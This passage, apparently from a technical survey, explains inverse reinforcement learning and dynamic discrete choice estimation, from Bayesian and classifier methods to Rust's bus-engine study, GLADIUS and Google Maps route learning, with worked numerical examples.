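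In a second paper from the same year, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) called the softmax assumption "rather awkward and hard to justify" and proposed a prior on the demonstrator's loss instead. An observer may not know what form the demonstrator's mistakes take, but may still be willing to say that the demonstrator is probably within some $\varepsilon$ of the best possible performance.

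The method first estimates the policy from the log, without reference to rewards, and draws plausible policies. It then calculates how much each policy would lose under each reward function in a list of candidates. For a given $\varepsilon$, all the reward functions under which the policy loses less than $\varepsilon$ share the probability equally, unless the observer has a reason to weight them differently. Finally, the method averages over the prior on $\varepsilon$.

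For example, suppose a policy would lose 0, 0.5 and 2 under three candidate reward functions, and the prior probability that the loss exceeds $\varepsilon$ is $e^{-\varepsilon}$. Values of $\varepsilon$ below 0.5 have probability 0.393, which all goes to the first candidate. Values between 0.5 and 2 have probability 0.471, which the first two candidates share equally. Values above 2 have the remaining 0.135, which all three share equally. The posterior probabilities are 0.674, 0.281 and 0.045.

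This assumption is weaker than softmax, but for any given policy it gives the most weight to the candidate that makes the demonstrator look best, so the method favours explanations that leave little to improve. A constant reward function makes every policy optimal and would always score at the top. Including it in an average doesn't change which policy is best, but it takes weight away from candidates that are informative about the demonstrator.

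Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prove a bound on the sampling error when the list of candidates is finite. With a discount factor of 0.95 and 10,000 sampled policies, the expected error in the estimated values is at most about 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 20. In a five-state test problem with plenty of data, the method consistently outperformed imitating the demonstrator. The softmax sampler converged slowly on the same data because candidates drawn from the prior rarely fit a long log.

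The paper also covers demonstrators with different preferences. With 20 tasks and one 50-step softmax demonstration of each, the earlier sampler beat the demonstrators even though it assumed a single reward function for all tasks, but its results slowly got worse as the number of tasks grew. A version that allowed each task its own reward function, drawn from a shared distribution, did better, and its advantage grew with the number of demonstrations.

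### Replacing the transition law with a matrix

Both 2011 methods compute the values of many candidate reward functions, which requires the transition law or at least beliefs about it. The first of Tossou and Dimitrakakis's two algorithms gets the values from the log instead. They call it the reward-prior model because it keeps the prior on reward functions.

The algorithm describes states and actions by features, such as the player's card total in blackjack. The reward is a weighted sum of reward features, $r(s,a)=g_R(s,a)^{\top}w_R$, and the action value is a weighted sum of value features, $Q(s,a)=g_Q(s,a)^{\top}w_Q$. The weights $w_R$ represent the preferences. The algorithm finds the corresponding $w_Q$ using a version of least-squares temporal differences that Lagoudakis and Parr (2003) developed for action values in *Least-Squares Policy Iteration*.

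The idea is that the value of one step should equal, on average, the reward for that step plus the discounted value of the next:

$$g_Q(s_t,a_t)^{\top}w_Q\;\approx\;g_R(s_t,a_t)^{\top}w_R+\gamma\,g_Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})^{\top}w_Q$$

Multiplying both sides by $g_Q(s_t,a_t)$ and adding up over the log gives a set of linear equations, $A\,w_Q=Z\,w_R$, with

$$A=\sum_t g_Q(s_t,a_t)\left[g_Q(s_t,a_t)-\gamma\,g_Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]^{\top},\qquad Z=\sum_t g_Q(s_t,a_t)\,g_R(s_t,a_t)^{\top}$$

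If $A$ is invertible, then $w_Q=C\,w_R$, where $C=A^{-1}Z$. $C$ depends only on the log, the features and $\gamma$, so the observer can compute it once and then get the values for any reward weights with a single multiplication.

A simplified thermostat shows the calculation. A room is either cold or warm. When it is cold, the tenant chooses between "heat" and "off". When it is warm, the heating cuts out and "off" is the only option. The reward depends only on whether the room is cold or warm, and $\gamma=0.5$. The log has seven steps:

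| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | cold | warm | cold | warm | cold | cold | cold |
| Action | heat | off | heat | off | off | off | heat |

There is one value feature for each combination that occurs, in the order cold-heat, cold-off, warm-off. The log contains six moves from one step to the next. Cold-heat occurs twice as the start of a move, and warm-off follows both times, so the first row of $A$ is $(2,\,0,\,-2\gamma)$. The other rows follow in the same way:

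$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&-1\\-0.5&1.5&0\\-0.5&-0.5&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Z=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1.4&0.6\\1.8&0.2\\0.8&1.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of $C$ gives the discounted numbers of cold and warm steps the tenant can expect after an action. In a cold room, these are 1.4 and 0.6 after "heat", and 1.8 and 0.2 after "off". The value of "heat" therefore exceeds the value of "off" by $0.4\,(w_{\text{warm}}-w_{\text{cold}})$, and the observer has worked this out without a model of how the room heats up.

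The observer then looks for the reward weights that make the logged actions most probable under softmax. The logarithm of that probability is

$$\sum_t\left[\beta\,g_Q(s_t,a_t)^{\top}C\,w_R-\ln\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\,g_Q(s_t,a')^{\top}C\,w_R}\right]$$

This function is concave in $w_R$, because the first term is linear and the second subtracts a convex function. Any local maximum is therefore a global maximum, and a standard optimiser can find it. With flat priors on everything, the observer can't separate the scale of $w_R$ from the value of $\beta$, so it can set $\beta$ to any positive number.

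The tenant chose "heat" three times out of five when the room was cold. The log-odds are $\ln(3/2)=0.405$, so with $\beta=1$ the tenant values a warm step more than a cold one by $0.405/0.4=1.01$. The standard error of this estimate is about 2.3, so we can't tell from five choices whether the tenant likes warmth. A full Bayesian posterior would show this uncertainty. For speed, Tossou and Dimitrakakis kept only the most probable weights, which with flat priors are the maximum-likelihood estimate.

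### The demonstrator's values or the best possible ones

Tossou and Dimitrakakis write the estimated values as $\hat{Q}^{*}$, the values of the best policy. But the calculation uses the actions that the demonstrator actually took next, including the poor ones, so it estimates $Q^{\pi}$, the values of continuing to act as the demonstrator does. Lagoudakis and Parr present the calculation as a method for evaluating a fixed policy.

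In the thermostat example, suppose warmth is worth 1 and cold 0. For a tenant who will keep leaving the heating off half the time, the matrix gives "heat" a value of 0.6 and "off" a value of 0.2. For a tenant who will always heat a cold room from then on, the values are 0.667 and 0.333. The difference is smaller for the second tenant because one missed hour of heating matters less if it is corrected in the next. An observer who used the second pair of values would infer from the same log that a warm step is worth 1.22 more than a cold one, instead of 1.01.

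The two sets of values differ only when the demonstrator is imperfect, and the difference then amounts to a change of noise model. The algorithm in effect assumes that the demonstrator foresees its own mistakes, although its formulas describe a demonstrator who ignores them.

It also affects how far the observer can improve on the demonstrator. In what Lagoudakis and Parr call the policy improvement step, the observer switches to always taking the action with the highest $Q^{\pi}$. If the values are exact, the new policy is at least as good as the old one. But a single step may not reach the best policy, and in the earlier train example it would stop at the direct train. To get further, the observer has to evaluate the new policy, improve it, and repeat. Least-squares policy iteration does this with the same data in every round, because only the next action in the formula for $A$ changes.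 It was tested on a four-state chain where an earlier method had switched endlessly between two bad policies. With 50 steps of data, it found the best policy in the second round, although its value estimates were still far from correct.

Those 50 steps came from random actions that covered every option, but a demonstrator usually leaves some untried. Suppose the tenant could also have heated a warm room but never did. The matrix $A$ would get a fourth row and a fourth column of zeros and would have no inverse. Lagoudakis and Parr suggest adding a small positive number along the diagonal. This makes the calculation possible but gives the untried action a value of zero, whatever its effect on the room would have been.

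Klein, Geist and colleagues had arrived at the same matrix a year earlier in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*. Their algorithm, SCIRL, estimates how much of each reward feature the expert can expect after each action and uses those amounts as the inputs to a classifier. They give a formula for the estimates that is identical to the one for $C$ and requires only recorded transitions, so Tossou and Dimitrakakis are mistaken in saying that SCIRL needs the real environment model.

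Klein and colleagues also acknowledge that if the log contains only the expert's own actions, they see "little hope" of estimating the expected features of any other action well. They therefore assume that a non-expert action merely delays the expert by one step, so that its expected features are $\gamma$ times those of the expert action. This assumption has no theoretical backing, but it worked well in a simulated motorway. After about 100 recorded steps, the best policy for the estimated reward function performed almost as well as the expert. Because the expert was optimal, this result shows that the method can copy an expert successfully.

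### Fitting action values directly

The second algorithm of Tossou and Dimitrakakis takes its name, the policy-optimality model, from the prior on the demonstrator's loss, but simplifies that approach until little of it remains. Considering every reward function for which a policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal is hard unless the list is finite. They therefore drop the reward function and let one set of weights $w_Q$ determine both the action values and the softmax policy. The observer maximises

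$$\sum_t\left[\beta\,g_Q(s_t,a_t)^{\top}w_Q-\ln\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\,g_Q(s_t,a')^{\top}w_Q}\right]$$

This is the previous formula with $w_Q$ in place of $C\,w_R$. It is multinomial logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier, which here predicts the demonstrator's action from the features. The formula includes neither the next state nor the discount factor, so an observer who shuffled the seven columns of the thermostat log would still estimate that "heat" is worth 0.405 more than "off" in a cold room.

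The algorithm does not use the transition law, so it can be applied when that law is unknown. The new policy takes the demonstrator's most likely action in each state. This finds the best policy only if that action is the best one in every state, as with always choosing the tenant's most frequent setting. If the demonstrator chooses by softmax but allows for its own later mistakes, the new policy is the result of one step of policy improvement on the demonstrator's policy.

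The fitted values contain more information than the most likely action alone, provided the observer also uses the recorded transitions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves this for the model with hidden tastes or an entropy bonus. The logarithms of the action probabilities are one of the reward functions that fit the recorded behaviour, so an observer can fit a classifier, use those logarithms as rewards, and compare any two policies in the same environment. The classifier therefore supplies everything the observer needs to know about the visible payoffs, and what remains is ordinary reinforcement learning from stored data.

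Recent Bayesian methods also start from action values. The samplers of 2011 had to solve a decision problem for every candidate reward function, which came to 10,000 problems per demonstration. Going the other way is much cheaper, since the reward is just the difference between the value of an action and the discounted value of what follows:

$$r(s,a)=Q^{*}(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')$$

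Bajgar, Abate and colleagues built a sampler on this observation in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues replaced sampling with a neural network that gives a mean and a standard deviation for each action value, and the correlations between action values. Their method was the first Bayesian one to learn from raw video-game images.

The main difference from the 2013 algorithm is the prior. Tossou and Dimitrakakis put a flat prior on the value weights, so only the demonstrator's choices affect the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues put the prior on rewards, so through the formula above the posterior also depends on the transitions. Action values that would require implausible rewards become less probable, even if they fit the choices. The transitions can come from the demonstrations, but the method works best with additional data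 from states the expert never visited, because the posterior is reliable only where there is some data.

### Results in three games

Tossou and Dimitrakakis tested both algorithms on blackjack, a grid and tic-tac-toe, with between 10 and 10,000 demonstrations.

| | Blackjack | Grid | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 201 | 1,024 (32 by 32) | at most 19,683 |
| Reward features | 14, from the player's total, the dealer's card and whether the player has a usable ace | 64, from the coordinates and thresholds on them | counts of lines with one, two or three marks, and similar patterns |
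| Source of chance | the cards | 30% of moves go in a random direction | the opponent |
| Demonstrator | optimal | optimal | minimax player facing random moves |
| Runs | 200 | 10 | 200 |

They compared the algorithms with seven others, all of which were given the transition law or could sample from it. These included the 2011 sampler, a maximum-entropy method, MWAL, and FIRL, which builds its own reward features by combining simpler ones.

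In blackjack, both new algorithms approached the optimal policy as the data grew, and they took much less computing time than the others. The reward-prior model also did better than FIRL, its strongest competitor. Even after 10,000 games, several of the other algorithms learned policies that drew another card in every hand. The paper lists the 2011 sampler among these failures but then reports that it improved with more data, so its result is unclear.

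The rival methods may always ask for another card because the reward features describe the hand and not the action. Asking for a card and stopping then earn the same immediate reward, but stopping ends the game. If the estimated reward is positive in every hand, it is always better to keep playing. This can't happen with a classifier, because it never plans with the reward function.

On the grid, where the agent earned positive rewards in two corner regions, the new algorithms and FIRL all improved with more demonstrations. The policy-optimality model was slightly ahead when there were few demonstrations. The maximum-entropy method and the 2011 sampler did not improve. The sampler probably failed to improve partly because it draws its candidates from the prior. With thousands of demonstrations, hardly any random draw of 64 weights comes close to fitting them.

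Tossou and Dimitrakakis correctly emphasise that their algorithms equalled or surpassed methods that knew the transition law. This is less surprising in blackjack and on the grid, because the demonstrators there were optimal. A perfect copy of them would have had zero loss, and copying doesn't require the transition law. These two experiments show that a logistic classifier can copy an optimal player as well as much more elaborate methods can, and with less computation.

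The choice of features also gave the algorithms some outside help. Before the main tests, the experimenters tuned each algorithm's settings, including the features, on a small set of demonstrations. They may have judged the settings by the loss, which depends on the true reward function. An observer of a real person couldn't do this, because they wouldn't know that function.

Tic-tac-toe was the only one of the three games in which the demonstrator's policy could be improved. The demonstrator was a minimax player, so it assumed a perfect opponent and chose at random among the moves that were best on that assumption, but its actual opponent moved at random. Against this random opponent, both new algorithms produced policies that outperformed the demonstrator, while the maximum-entropy method only matched it and FIRL failed completely. The new policies also never lost to a perfect opponent.

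### How a classifier can beat the player it copies

Tossou and Dimitrakakis attribute the improvement to the fact that their algorithms allow for a suboptimal expert and look for its true reward function in order to outperform it. This could be right for the reward-prior model, because its matrix comes from games against a random opponent. If the model learns that three in a row is good, its action values reflect how often each move led to a win in those games.

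It can't be right for the policy-optimality model, which has no reward function and ignores what happens after each move. The model learns only from the demonstrator's choices, which are uninformative in the positions that matter most. With perfect play, every opening move in tic-tac-toe leads to a draw, so the demonstrator plays all nine equally often. A classifier with a separate weight for every position and move would have no basis for preferring any of them.

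The improvement therefore has to come from the features, which pool evidence across positions. In some positions, a move that creates two threats wins by force, and the demonstrator prefers it to moves that only draw. The classifier then gives such patterns a higher weight everywhere, including in positions where a perfect opponent could defend against them. As a result, the new policy prefers threatening moves where the demonstrator was indifferent, and random opponents often fail to block them. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly. A simple test would be to give the classifier one feature per position and move, which should remove the advantage if the explanation is right.

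Pooling also helps with ordinary mistakes. Suppose a demonstrator picks the better of two actions 60% of the time, and the log contains five choices in each of 100 states. Taking the more frequent action in each state separately is right in 68% of states. If the same action is best in all 100 states and a single feature covers them, the observer can use all 500 choices together and will almost certainly get every state right. But if the other action is better in ten of those states, the observer will get all ten wrong, while the demonstrator would have been right there 60% of the time. Overall, this is still an improvement from 60% to 90%, unless mistakes in those ten states are especially harmful.

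Estimating a reward function is another way to pool evidence. In *Learning from Demonstrations*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin compared a plain classifier with two methods that estimate rewards, including SCIRL, in 100 randomly generated environments with 50 to 100 states each. The experts were optimal, and the classifier had a separate value for every state and action, so it couldn't generalise. When every state-action pair had its own random reward, the classifier did better as the data grew. Estimating rewards worked better when only a few pairs had rewards or when the reward depended only on the state. In those cases there is less to learn about the rewards, and the observer can use the transition law to apply what it learns to states that the log doesn't cover. The reward-based methods had an advantage because the experimenters used the true transition law to turn the estimated rewards into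 policies.

The motorway experiment of Klein and colleagues fits this pattern. Their features divided the road into 729 separate situations, so a plain classifier could not apply what it learned in one situation to another. After 400 recorded steps it still did worse than SCIRL did after about ten. Tossou and Dimitrakakis used threshold features for their grid, such as "$x$ is below 12", which apply to many cells at once. Ten demonstrations of eight steps cover at most 80 of the 1,024 cells, but every step in the lower left of the grid helps the classifier learn which way to go there.

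Piot and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse a classifier can do than the player it copies. If it is trained on the states that player usually visits, the loss is at most $2\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times its error rate, where $r_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. With their discount factor of 0.99, an error rate of 1% allows a loss of $200\,r_{\max}$, which is the entire range of possible values. The bound limits only losses, so a classifier may also do better than the player it copies.

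They also changed the transition probabilities after the demonstrations, but not which states could follow which. When rewards were sparse or depended only on the state, and there was enough data, the estimated reward functions led to better policies than a perfect copy of the expert's old behaviour. When each state-action pair had a separate random reward, the classifier remained better because the expert's old policy was still nearly right.

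## Bus engines and road routes: preferences estimated from field records

Unlike the simulated games in the previous section, field records come from people whose reward functions nobody knows. Rust's 1987 study of the bus superintendent Harold Zurcher is the best-known case, and economists still test new estimation methods on versions of Zurcher's problem.

### Sixty engine replacements

Rust had monthly odometer readings and engine records for 162 buses between December 1974 and May 1985. The main estimates use 8,156 monthly decisions from 104 of these buses. Zurcher chose to replace the engine in only 60 of those decisions.

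The state is the mileage since the last replacement, in 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. Each month Zurcher either keeps the engine and pays for maintenance, or replaces it, which returns the mileage to zero. In the main version of the model, maintenance costs rise linearly with mileage and include the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down on the road. A replacement has a fixed cost. Each option also has a hidden payoff that varies from month to month. For example, Zurcher might hear from a mechanic that an engine is burning oil.

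Rust first estimated the transition law by counting transitions. He assumed that a bus covers the same distance on average whatever the age of its engine, so he could pool the data from all months. A bus stayed in the same mileage interval in 35% of months, moved up one interval in 64% and two in 1%. Rust also assumed that Zurcher knew these probabilities.

Rust then searched for the costs that made Zurcher's decisions most probable. With a discount factor of 0.9999 a month, the estimated cost of a replacement is 9.76, and the monthly cost of maintenance rises by 0.0026 for every 5,000 miles. The standard errors are about 13% and 24% of these estimates, respectively. Both costs are in units of the hidden payoffs' scale, but their ratio shows that a replacement costs as much as 93 months of the extra maintenance that a bus needs at 200,000 miles. An observer who knows the price of a replacement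 in dollars can convert both costs to dollars.

The ratio depends heavily on how far ahead Zurcher is assumed to have looked. With a discount factor of zero, the estimated replacement cost is 7.3 and the maintenance cost is about 27 times higher than in the forward-looking version. A manager who ignores the future would replace an engine only to avoid this month's maintenance bill, so only a very high bill can explain the replacements. The forward-looking version fits the records better, but Rust set its discount factor in advance.

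### Solving the manager's problem for every candidate

To see how the estimation works, suppose each engine in a smaller fleet is new, used or old. If the manager keeps an engine for a month, a new or used one moves to the next stage with probability ½, and an old one stays old. Keeping an engine costs nothing if it is new, $c$ if it is used and $2c$ if it is old. The manager can instead replace a used or old engine at a cost of $K$ and start the next month with a new one. The discount factor is 0.9. In the records, the manager replaces used engines in 10% of months and old ones in 30%.

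Rust's nested fixed-point method finds $c$ and $K$ as follows:

1. Estimate the transition law from the records.
2. Pick candidate values for $c$ and $K$.
3. Solve the manager's decision problem for these values.
4. Calculate how probable the recorded decisions are under the solution.
5. Change the candidates to raise that probability, and go back to step 3 until it stops rising.

In step 3, the observer has to find three values that satisfy

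$$V_{\text{new}}=0.9\left(\tfrac12V_{\text{new}}+\tfrac12V_{\text{used}}\right)$$

$$V_{\text{used}}=\ln\left(e^{-c+0.9(\frac12V_{\text{used}}+\frac12V_{\text{old}})}+e^{-K+0.9V_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

$$V_{\text{old}}=\ln\left(e^{-2c+0.9V_{\text{old}}}+e^{-K+0.9V_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

The values appear on both sides of the equations. The observer can start with a guess, calculate the right-hand sides, use the results as the next guess, and repeat until the values stop changing. These final values are the fixed point. The method is called "nested" because the search for $c$ and $K$ repeats this calculation for each pair it tries.

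With candidate costs $c=1$ and $K=5$, the manager would replace 18% of used engines and 48% of old ones each month. If the records cover 100 months with used engines and 100 with old ones, they are about 10,000 times less probable under these costs than under costs that fit exactly. The search ends at $c=0.86$ and $K=5.58$, which reproduce both observed replacement frequencies.

Repeated guessing is slow when the manager is patient. Each round is only guaranteed to multiply the error by at most the discount factor, so with a factor of 0.9999, halving the error can take almost 7,000 rounds. Rawat and Rust recommend Newton's method, which needs few rounds, but the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of states. The calculation is manageable with 90 mileage intervals but impossible with ten state variables of 20 values each, which give about $10^{13}$ states.

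### A shortcut through the observed frequencies

In 1993, Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid solving the problem for every candidate. The manager's observed choices already reflect the solution, so the observer can work backwards from them. Under the hidden-payoff model, the value of a state equals the value of any action in it minus the logarithm of that action's probability:

$$V(s)=Q(s,a)-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

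The manager keeps old engines in 70% of months, and $-\ln 0.7=0.357$. The equation for old engines therefore becomes $V_{\text{old}}=-2c+0.9V_{\text{old}}+0.357$, which gives $V_{\text{old}}=3.57-20c$. The same step for used engines gives $V_{\text{used}}=3.11-18.2c$, and then $V_{\text{new}}=2.54-14.9c$. With these formulas, the log-odds of replacing a used and an old engine are

$$-2.197=4.793\,c-K-0.714,\qquad -0.847=6.612\,c-K-0.920$$

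Solving two linear equations replaces the whole search and gives the same answer, $c=0.86$ and $K=5.58$. Rawat and Rust explain that the shortcut works in much the same way in larger problems if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The observer solves one linear system for each feature and one for the hidden payoffs, then fits the weights by ordinary softmax regression.

However, all the noise in the frequencies carries over into the estimated costs. Zurcher's 60 replacements can fall in at most 60 of the 90 mileage intervals, so at least 30 intervals have an observed replacement rate of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The observer therefore has to smooth the frequencies across intervals before taking logarithms. As a remedy, Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed in 2002 to use the estimated costs to calculate better choice probabilities, estimate the costs again, and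 repeat. If this procedure converges, it gives the same estimates as applying the nested method to the choices alone.

### Leaving out the transition law

Both methods still need the transition law, which is easy to estimate for an odometer but not for a state with dozens of variables. Adusumilli and Eckardt keep Hotz and Miller's approach but estimate the expected future features and hidden payoffs by least-squares temporal differences, the method behind the matrix $C$ in the previous section. They then correct the final estimates for errors in this step. According to Rawat and Rust, the nested method is more precise if the analyst has a correct and simple formula for the transition law. Adusumilli and Eckardt expect the ranking to reverse as that formula gets more complicated.

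Their basic method requires the analyst to choose features for the values in advance. They also offer a version that accepts neural networks, but Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, argue that this kind of repeated fitting can become unstable. Kang et al. train neural networks by gradient descent in their method, GLADIUS, and prove that it converges to the right action values if the networks are flexible enough and the data plentiful.

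Training such a network to minimise the sum of squared temporal-difference errors over the recorded steps gives the wrong action values when the next state is random. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the temporal-difference error is $r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)$, which measures how far the action values are from being consistent across that step.

In the small fleet, the correct values are $V_{\text{used}}=-12.45$ and $V_{\text{old}}=-13.54$. If the manager keeps a used engine, the next state is used or old with equal probability. With the correct action values, the error is therefore +0.49 in half of the months and −0.49 in the other half. The errors average zero, as they should, but their squares average 0.244. The observer can lower that number by moving $V_{\text{used}}$ and $V_{\text{old}}$ closer together, which understates how much it costs to have an old engine. More data won't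 help, because the squared error measures two things at once:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\text{temporal-difference error})^2\right]=(\text{average error})^2+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\left[V(s')\right]$$

Only the first term indicates a mistake in the action values. The second reflects chance in the environment, and here it is $0.81\times 0.302=0.244$, which is the entire total.

The correction is to estimate the second term and subtract it. GLADIUS trains a second network, $\zeta(s,a)$, to predict the average value of the next state. This is an ordinary regression on the recorded transitions, with no need for a model of how they arise. The observer then chooses $Q$ to minimise the average of

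$$-\ln\pi_Q(a\mid s)+\mathbf{1}\{a=a_0\}\left[\left(r+\gamma V_Q(s')-Q(s,a)\right)^2-\gamma^2\left(V_Q(s')-\zeta(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

The first term makes $Q$ fit the recorded choices. The bracketed term applies only to the anchor action $a_0$, whose reward the observer knows, and sets the level of $Q$. Training alternates between improving $\zeta$ for the current $Q$ and improving $Q$ for the current $\zeta$. After training, the reward of any action is $Q(s,a)-\gamma\zeta(s,a)$.

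### Tests on simulated buses

Kang and colleagues tested their estimates on simulated buses rather than Zurcher's records, because nobody knows Zurcher's true costs. Mileages ranged from 1 to 20, the maintenance cost equalled the mileage, the replacement cost was 5 and the discount factor was 0.95. Each month, mileage rose by 1, 2, 3 or 4 units with equal probability, and each bus ran for 100 months. The simulated managers followed the softmax model exactly.

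The table gives the average percentage error in the estimated rewards. The nested fixed-point method had an advantage because it received the true transition law and the correct form of the cost function. SAmQ, which groups similar states, ran out of memory with the largest datasets.

| Simulated buses | Nested fixed point | GLADIUS | SAmQ | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 80.55 |
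| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 72.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 | not available | 46.45 |

GLADIUS surprisingly beats the nested method, which starts with much more information. Kang and colleagues explain that the test weights each mileage by how often it occurs, and most buses have a very low mileage. Their detailed results for 1,000 buses confirm this. About 71% of the maintenance decisions are at mileage 1, where the GLADIUS estimate is correct to three decimals. At mileage 10, which does not occur in the test data, its error is 6.4%, compared with 1.2% for the nested method. If all mileages from 1 to 10 counted equally, the average error would be 2.7% for GLADIUS and 1.2% for the nested method. The rare states matter to an observer who wants a new policy, because if a company decided to keep its engines longer, its buses would reach high mileages much more often.

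GLADIUS is more useful where the older method can't run. Kang and colleagues added irrelevant state variables without marking them as irrelevant. GLADIUS's error was 1.2% with two of these variables, 6.1% with 20, and 11.4% with 100, when there were around $10^{130}$ possible states.

GLADIUS was also tested on three simulated control tasks with a known score, so the learned policies could be compared with the expert they were trained on. In one task, landing a spacecraft, GLADIUS averaged 107% of the expert's score with a single demonstration, and behaviour cloning averaged 103%. With seven demonstrations, the figures were 101% and 106%. Since behaviour cloning, which only copies the expert, also beat it, the gain doesn't show that estimating preferences helped. The expert's score varied much more between landings than the learned policies' scores did, so those policies may have avoided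 some of the expert's bad landings.

### Classification, regression and confidence intervals

Van der Laan and several co-authors have split the task into steps that standard software can do. The first step is the classifier of the previous section, which supplies the logarithms of the choice probabilities as stand-in rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also shows how to get from these to the actual rewards, which predictions for a changed environment require. If $g(s)$ is the known payoff of a reference action $a_0$, then

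$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_0)+g(s)$$

Here $Q$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and the reference action from then on, under the stand-in reward $\ln\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)$. The observer can estimate $Q$ by repeated regression. Each round predicts the stand-in reward plus the discounted value of the next state, as estimated in the previous round. Those earlier estimates stay fixed during the regression, so random next states add noise but not the bias that GLADIUS must correct.

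In the small fleet, if the observer knows from an invoice that replacing an engine costs 5.58, the procedure gives payoffs of −0.86 for keeping a used engine and −1.71 for keeping an old one. It recovers the linear increase in costs without assuming it.

The reference can be a mixture of actions as well as a single action, as long as the observer knows the mixture's average payoff in each state. This helps when the natural reference action is rare, as engine replacement was for Zurcher, who chose it in less than 1% of months. In the paper's experiments, the method was more stable than DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method, when the reference action was rare or there were many actions.

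Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, add confidence intervals. Flexible methods such as neural networks smooth the data, which introduces small systematic errors, and an interval that ignored these would be too narrow or wrongly centred. They work out how sensitive the estimate is to errors in the choice probabilities and the transition law, then use the recorded choices and transitions to estimate and remove the main effect of those errors. This gives valid intervals for the value of a proposed policy, or for how well the demonstrator would do after losing some options.

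An observer could therefore report with 95% confidence that a new replacement schedule is better than Zurcher's. But the interval covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of records. It assumes that the softmax model is right and that the observer knows the discount factor, and it does not address whether the hidden payoffs are real.

### Whether the manager needs help

Whether a rule improves on the manager's policy depends on whether the hidden payoffs are real. In the small fleet, the best fixed rule is to keep every used engine and replace every old one immediately. Starting with a new engine, this rule has a total discounted cost of 12.60. The manager's policy costs 13.09 in maintenance and replacements, so the rule appears to save 0.49. If the hidden payoffs are real, they lower the manager's net cost to 10.18, and switching to the rule would raise it by 2.42.

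Rust's model treats the hidden payoffs as real, so in that model no rule based on mileage alone can improve on Zurcher's decisions. The company could do better only by changing something else, for example by giving Zurcher better information about the engines or finding a cheaper supplier.

Rust instead used the estimates to predict how many engines the company would replace at different prices. If the price of an engine in the small fleet rises by 18%, from 5.58 to 6.58, and we solve the manager's problem again, monthly replacements should fall from 10% to 5% of used engines and from 30% to 19% of old ones.

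A company can check such a prediction when prices change. A claim that a new policy serves the manager better is much harder to check. The company could try the policy and add up the invoices, but they don't show everything the manager cares about. A manager may accept higher repair bills to avoid breakdowns during the school run, which would look like waste to someone who saw only the invoices.

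### Google Maps and the driver's own route

The largest published application differs in that Google started with a map of the roads. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) treat each stretch of road as a state and each turn as an action whose outcome is certain. The network has about 200 million states. They trained a reward model on 110 million trips. Most of the model's 360 million parameters are separate adjustments for individual stretches of road.

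Estimating rewards makes sense here because every destination creates a new decision problem. A policy would have to specify which turn to take for every combination of location and destination. A reward function needs only one number for each possible move, and a standard route-finding algorithm can use those numbers to find the best path to any destination.

The paper reports that "route quality" improved by 16% to 24%. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that this is the relative increase in the share of trips for which the suggested route exactly matches the one the driver took. For driving worldwide, that share rose from 42.8% with Google's previous method to 49.6%. The 24% is for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers, for which Barnes and colleagues had no worldwide data. They also measured the overlap between suggested and actual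 routes, which rose by only about 4% worldwide, from 0.691 to 0.721.

None of these measures can show that a suggested route is better than the driver's own. The driver's route always gets a perfect score, so any other suggestion counts as a failure, even if the driver would have preferred it. If a driver misses a turn and takes a detour, the algorithm gets credit for suggesting the detour. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor GPS data or unusual length, but acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will still not reflect what drivers want. The drivers were also using Google's navigation during these trips. Many were probably following a route it had suggested, so their choices are weaker evidence of their own preferences.

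The study also shows that such a test reveals little about the noise model. Its new algorithm assumes that drivers weigh up all possible paths for a set number of steps, called the horizon, and then follow the best path to their destination. With a horizon of one step, this is the Boltzmann model, and with an unlimited horizon it is the maximum-entropy model. In nine test cities, the most detailed versions of these two models matched 49.9% and 50.1% of car trips, and the new algorithm matched 50.3%. These differences are so small that the choice between the models is mostly a matter of convenience. Barnes and colleagues report that a horizon of ten steps gave the best routes and made training 70% faster than the maximum-entropy method.

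Some of the learned rewards reflect errors in how the map describes the environment, rather than drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, Google's map listed a road as private because it had a gate, so the old system sent drivers on a long detour down a narrow street. The gate was almost never closed, and many drivers went straight through. The model therefore learned a large positive reward for that stretch of road. This improved the suggested route, but the reward would be misleading if Google corrected the map without removing the reward.

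Here the algorithm improved on Google's earlier suggestions by learning from people who knew the road. A visitor to Nottingham might well get a better route than they would have found alone, because the model combines the experience of many local drivers. To measure that benefit, Google would have to offer different routes to similar drivers and see which they prefer. Barnes mentions live experiments in which the model produced "intuitive wins" for users, but gives no figures.

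## Helicopter flight and ball-in-a-cup: estimating preferences with further trials

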